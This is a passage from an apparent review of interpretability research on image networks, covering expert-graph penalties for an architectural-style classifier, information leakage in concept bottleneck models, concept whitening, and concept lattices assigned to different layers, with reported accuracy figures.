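Suppose the detector reports a rounded arch on a Gothic façade, and this raises the score for Gothic by 0.2. Rounded arches are not typical of Gothic buildings, so $K = -1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. If a pointed arch raised the score by the same amount, $\beta$ would be 0. The simplest version multiplies the detector's loss by $1 + \beta$, here 1.2, so training corrects the detector more strongly in such cases. The penalty applies only to the detector, and the program retrains the classifier from scratch after each round.

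Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tried weighting each detected element separately and weighting all the elements in a photograph by its largest penalty. They also tried $e^{\beta}$ in place of $1 + \beta$. They measured disagreement with the experts by counting the links between elements and styles that the classifier relied on but the graph did not support:

| Training | Accuracy | Disagreement with the graph |
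|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| Each element, $1 + \beta$ | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| Each element, $e^{\beta}$ | 88.6% | 1.16 |
| Whole photograph, $1 + \beta$ | 87.2% | 0.55 |
| Whole photograph, $e^{\beta}$ | 88.6% | 1.09 |

The version most aligned with the experts cut disagreement with them by about two-fifths without reducing accuracy. Its 0.4-point gain in accuracy means little, because it amounts to one photograph in a test set of about 218. The two most accurate versions disagreed with the experts more than the network trained without any penalty did, so a more accurate network does not necessarily reason more like the experts.

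The graph alone was a poor classifier. Simply adding up the evidence for each style from the detected elements gave an accuracy of 54.8%. The trained classifier must therefore have learned something that isn't in the graph, such as how strongly each element indicates a style.

On PASCAL-Part, a collection of everyday objects with labelled parts, the method hardly helped. The best penalty reduced disagreement only from 0.45 to 0.42 and lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 80.3%. An ordinary ResNet that did not have to work from parts reached 87.2%. The graph for this collection lists the same parts for a car as for a bus, and uses the single item "leg" for both people and sheep. A "part of" graph can organise a network's decisions only if the objects the network has to recognise have different parts in the graph.

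### How a concept can carry other information

The façade network resembles a concept bottleneck model, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines as two steps:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first predicts concepts $\hat{c}$ from an input $x$, and the second predicts the label $\hat{y}$ from those concepts alone. In principle, someone can then read the concepts behind a decision and correct any that are wrong.

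However, a concept's name may not describe all the information its neuron carries. Suppose a neuron for "rounded arch" has an activation of 0.95 for Renaissance façades with such an arch and 0.80 for Baroque ones. Both values indicate a rounded arch, so the neuron detects the concept perfectly. But the classifier can tell the two styles apart by checking whether the activation is above 0.9, so the neuron also carries information about style that its name doesn't describe.

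Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the task, as in this example, from leakage about other concepts. For the task, it defines leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. A predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ leaks if it contains more information about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does.

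*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that a model can predict the concepts accurately and still have leakage. The problem is hard to notice because it need not make the final answers worse, and can even make them suspiciously good. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best achievable from the true concepts. If cars and buses had exactly the same listed parts and were equally common, nobody could use a correct list of parts to tell them apart more than half the time. A model that did so 80% of the time would have to be using other information.

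*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly, by giving each image the concept labels of another image and retraining the model. The labels then contain no information about the image, so a model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way. The paper finds that a popular design that needs no human concept labels leaks strongly, because its classifier uses the exact strength of each concept. The paper's own model shows no sign of leakage in its tests.

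A low leakage score can also be misleading. Of the four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one scored only 0.0017 for leakage about the task, while an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523. But the low-scoring model predicts its label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its score is low partly because the prediction doesn't depend on the concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding each concept to yes or no as one remedy. This would turn both 0.95 and 0.80 into "yes" and remove the difference between the styles. Some leakage could remain if the neuron's mistakes depended on the style, for example if it output "yes" for doubtful arches more often on Renaissance façades.

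### Giving early layers the names of objects

Concept bottlenecks usually put all their concepts in one layer near the output. A method called concept whitening can tie concepts to a layer at any depth, so researchers can use it to see what happens when they tie an object's name to an early layer.

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, add a step to one layer of an image network. The step first "whitens" the layer's activations, which means shifting and rescaling them so that each axis has the same spread and no two axes are correlated. It then rotates them so that example images of each concept have high values on that concept's axis:

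$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^{\top}\, \psi(x)$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the whitened activation for image $x$, $X_j$ is a set of $n_j$ example images of concept $j$, and $q_j$ is the axis for that concept. The axes must stay at right angles to each other. In the Network Dissection experiment, a random rotation made neurons harder to name without losing information. Concept whitening searches for a rotation that makes them easier to name.

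Adding the step to four networks trained to recognise scenes changed their accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. But each test imposed only three concepts and left the layer's other axes free, so naming every axis in a layer could change accuracy more.

In the 16th layer of a ResNet-18, the images with the highest values on each axis matched its name. In the second layer, they did not:

| Name of the axis | What the strongest images in the second layer showed |
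|---|---|
| Airplane | white or grey objects on a blue background |
| Bed | warm colours |
| Person | vertical streaks of light on a dark background |

In the early layers, a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis. In later layers, it ranked higher on the "bed" axis. Chen and colleagues interpret such colours as simple characteristics that approximate the concept. This helps in studying how a network comes to recognise aeroplanes, but anyone who took the axis's name literally would wrongly think the second layer detects them.

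Even in later layers, the name may be only roughly right. A photograph of a sunset ranked low for "airplane" in the second layer and higher in later ones. Chen and colleagues suggest the network may be using the sky to detect aeroplanes.

Whitening separated the concepts better than an ordinary network did. The similarity between images of different concepts, relative to that between images of the same concept, fell from 0.94 to 0.35. Simply training the neurons to classify the concepts reduced it only to 0.85.

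This separation is a problem when concepts form a hierarchy. If 10% of images show a dog and 20% show any animal, dogs included, the two concepts have a correlation of about 0.67. Whitening forces the correlation between their axes to zero, so the axes cannot both follow their concepts exactly. Chen and colleagues say that complete decorrelation may be too strict for related concepts, such as "airplane" and "sky", and suggest giving each group of related concepts a set of axes that are allowed to correlate with each other.

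### Different concepts for different layers

The obvious response to the blue backgrounds is to give early layers concepts that suit those layers. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hierarchy, and is the closest existing test of matching the levels of a hierarchy to the layers of a network.

The method starts with a table of categories and their attributes. Dogs, cats and tigers are all animals and vertebrates, but only cats and tigers are feline. The set "animal, vertebrate" is more general than "animal, vertebrate, feline" because more categories share it. Arranging all such sets by generality produces a hierarchy called a concept lattice.

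To match the lattice to the network, a program groups the activations in each block of layers into clusters and calculates the average number of categories per cluster. A cluster might contain 30 categories in an early block and only 4 in a late one. The program matches these averages to the sizes of the groups in the lattice, so it assigns general attributes to earlier blocks than specific ones.

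Each chosen block then has to predict its attributes and narrow down the possible categories. For example, "whiskers" and "fur" might leave cats, dogs, lions and tigers, and "domesticated" in a later block would leave cats and dogs. If $s_j$ is the list of category scores from the $j$th chosen block, the narrowed scores are

$$\hat{s}_j = s_j \times \sigma(s_{j-1})$$

where $\sigma$ turns each earlier score into a number between 0 and 1. If the earlier block gives "tortoise" 0.01, a later score of 5 shrinks to 0.05.

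Vemuri and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary concept bottleneck and with a version that used the lattice's attributes but put them all after the last block:

| Test images | Ordinary bottleneck | Lattice after the last block | Lattice at different depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (100 kinds of things) | 88.3% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 90.4% | 88.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR100 (small images in 100 categories) | 76.6% | 82.4% | 79.5% |

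Spreading the attributes over different depths worked better on two collections and worse on the third. On ImageNet100, the gain seems to depend on the narrowing, because accuracy without it was only 88.2%. Moving the general attributes from the third of four blocks to the second also lowered final accuracy, from 91.9% to 90.7%.

The categories within clusters also became less mixed deeper in the network, but the training rewards the chosen blocks for forming such groups, which weakens this as evidence for a natural hierarchy. In one example with an ordinary bottleneck, swans and geese separated from other categories only in the last block. The new model grouped things associated with water in the second block, birds in the third and black swans in the last.

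This order runs from general to specific, as in the ImageNet networks that Alsallakh's team studied. But an attribute that many categories share may still be hard to recognise visually. For example, an early layer limited to colours and textures could at best learn a stand-in for "vertebrate", as happened with "airplane" in the concept whitening experiments.

Other recent models organise the concepts without matching them to the network's depth. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) places them along the branches of a decision tree, and *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) makes predictions and explanations at several levels of abstraction. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks whether a model that reports a specific concept, such as "school", also reports the broader one, "building". On one collection of scenes, at a strict setting, an ordinary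 model without a hierarchy did so only 8% of the time, even though its concept names fit a WordNet hierarchy. The paper's own model was more than twice as consistent at the strictest setting.

### Whether the label is more than a name

An imposed name is useful only if the neuron detects the named thing and the network uses the neuron's output. Several experiments test whether the network uses that output. Chen and colleagues shuffled the values on one axis across images and measured how much errors increased. Shuffling the "airplane" axis clearly harmed recognition of airfields but made almost no difference for bedrooms.

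Vemuri and colleagues corrected attributes in images that their model had misclassified. Correcting general attributes in the block where the right category had dropped out fixed more mistakes than correcting attributes only at the end. They also switched off 1% of the attributes at random, both in their model and in one whose hierarchy came from GPT-4:

| Hierarchy | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
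|---|---|---|---|
| Concept lattice | 91.9% → 60.6% | 92.1% → 91.5% | 79.5% → 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | 91.5% → 89.2% | 92.7% → 92.3% | 80.4% → 76.2% |

They treat a large fall as a sign of little leakage, since the model has no other way to get the information. The lattice model seems to depend heavily on its attributes in two of the collections. But it lost just 0.6 points in AwA2, the only collection whose attributes came from experts rather than a language model, so by the same reasoning it may leak there.

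A large fall also cannot show that the names are right, as with the "bed" neuron. A neuron called "airplane" could actually respond to blue backgrounds and still matter just as much for recognising airfields.

The objection that a forced label may be only a name therefore applies most to early layers, where concept whitening produced plainly wrong labels, and less to late layers trained on many labelled examples. The façade network's detector learned from elements that experts had marked on the photographs, and the classifier receives only the detector's 14 numbers. The names of those numbers have a much firmer basis than a name chosen for a neuron after training, although the numbers could still carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

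Useful features may have no name in the graph. InceptionV1 learned high-low frequency detectors that nobody had specified, and a network restricted to a graph's concepts would have to do without such features or encode them in neurons named after something else. On PASCAL-Part, the network that used only named parts was almost five percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet. Leakage might have reduced that gap, but only by making the neurons' names less accurate.
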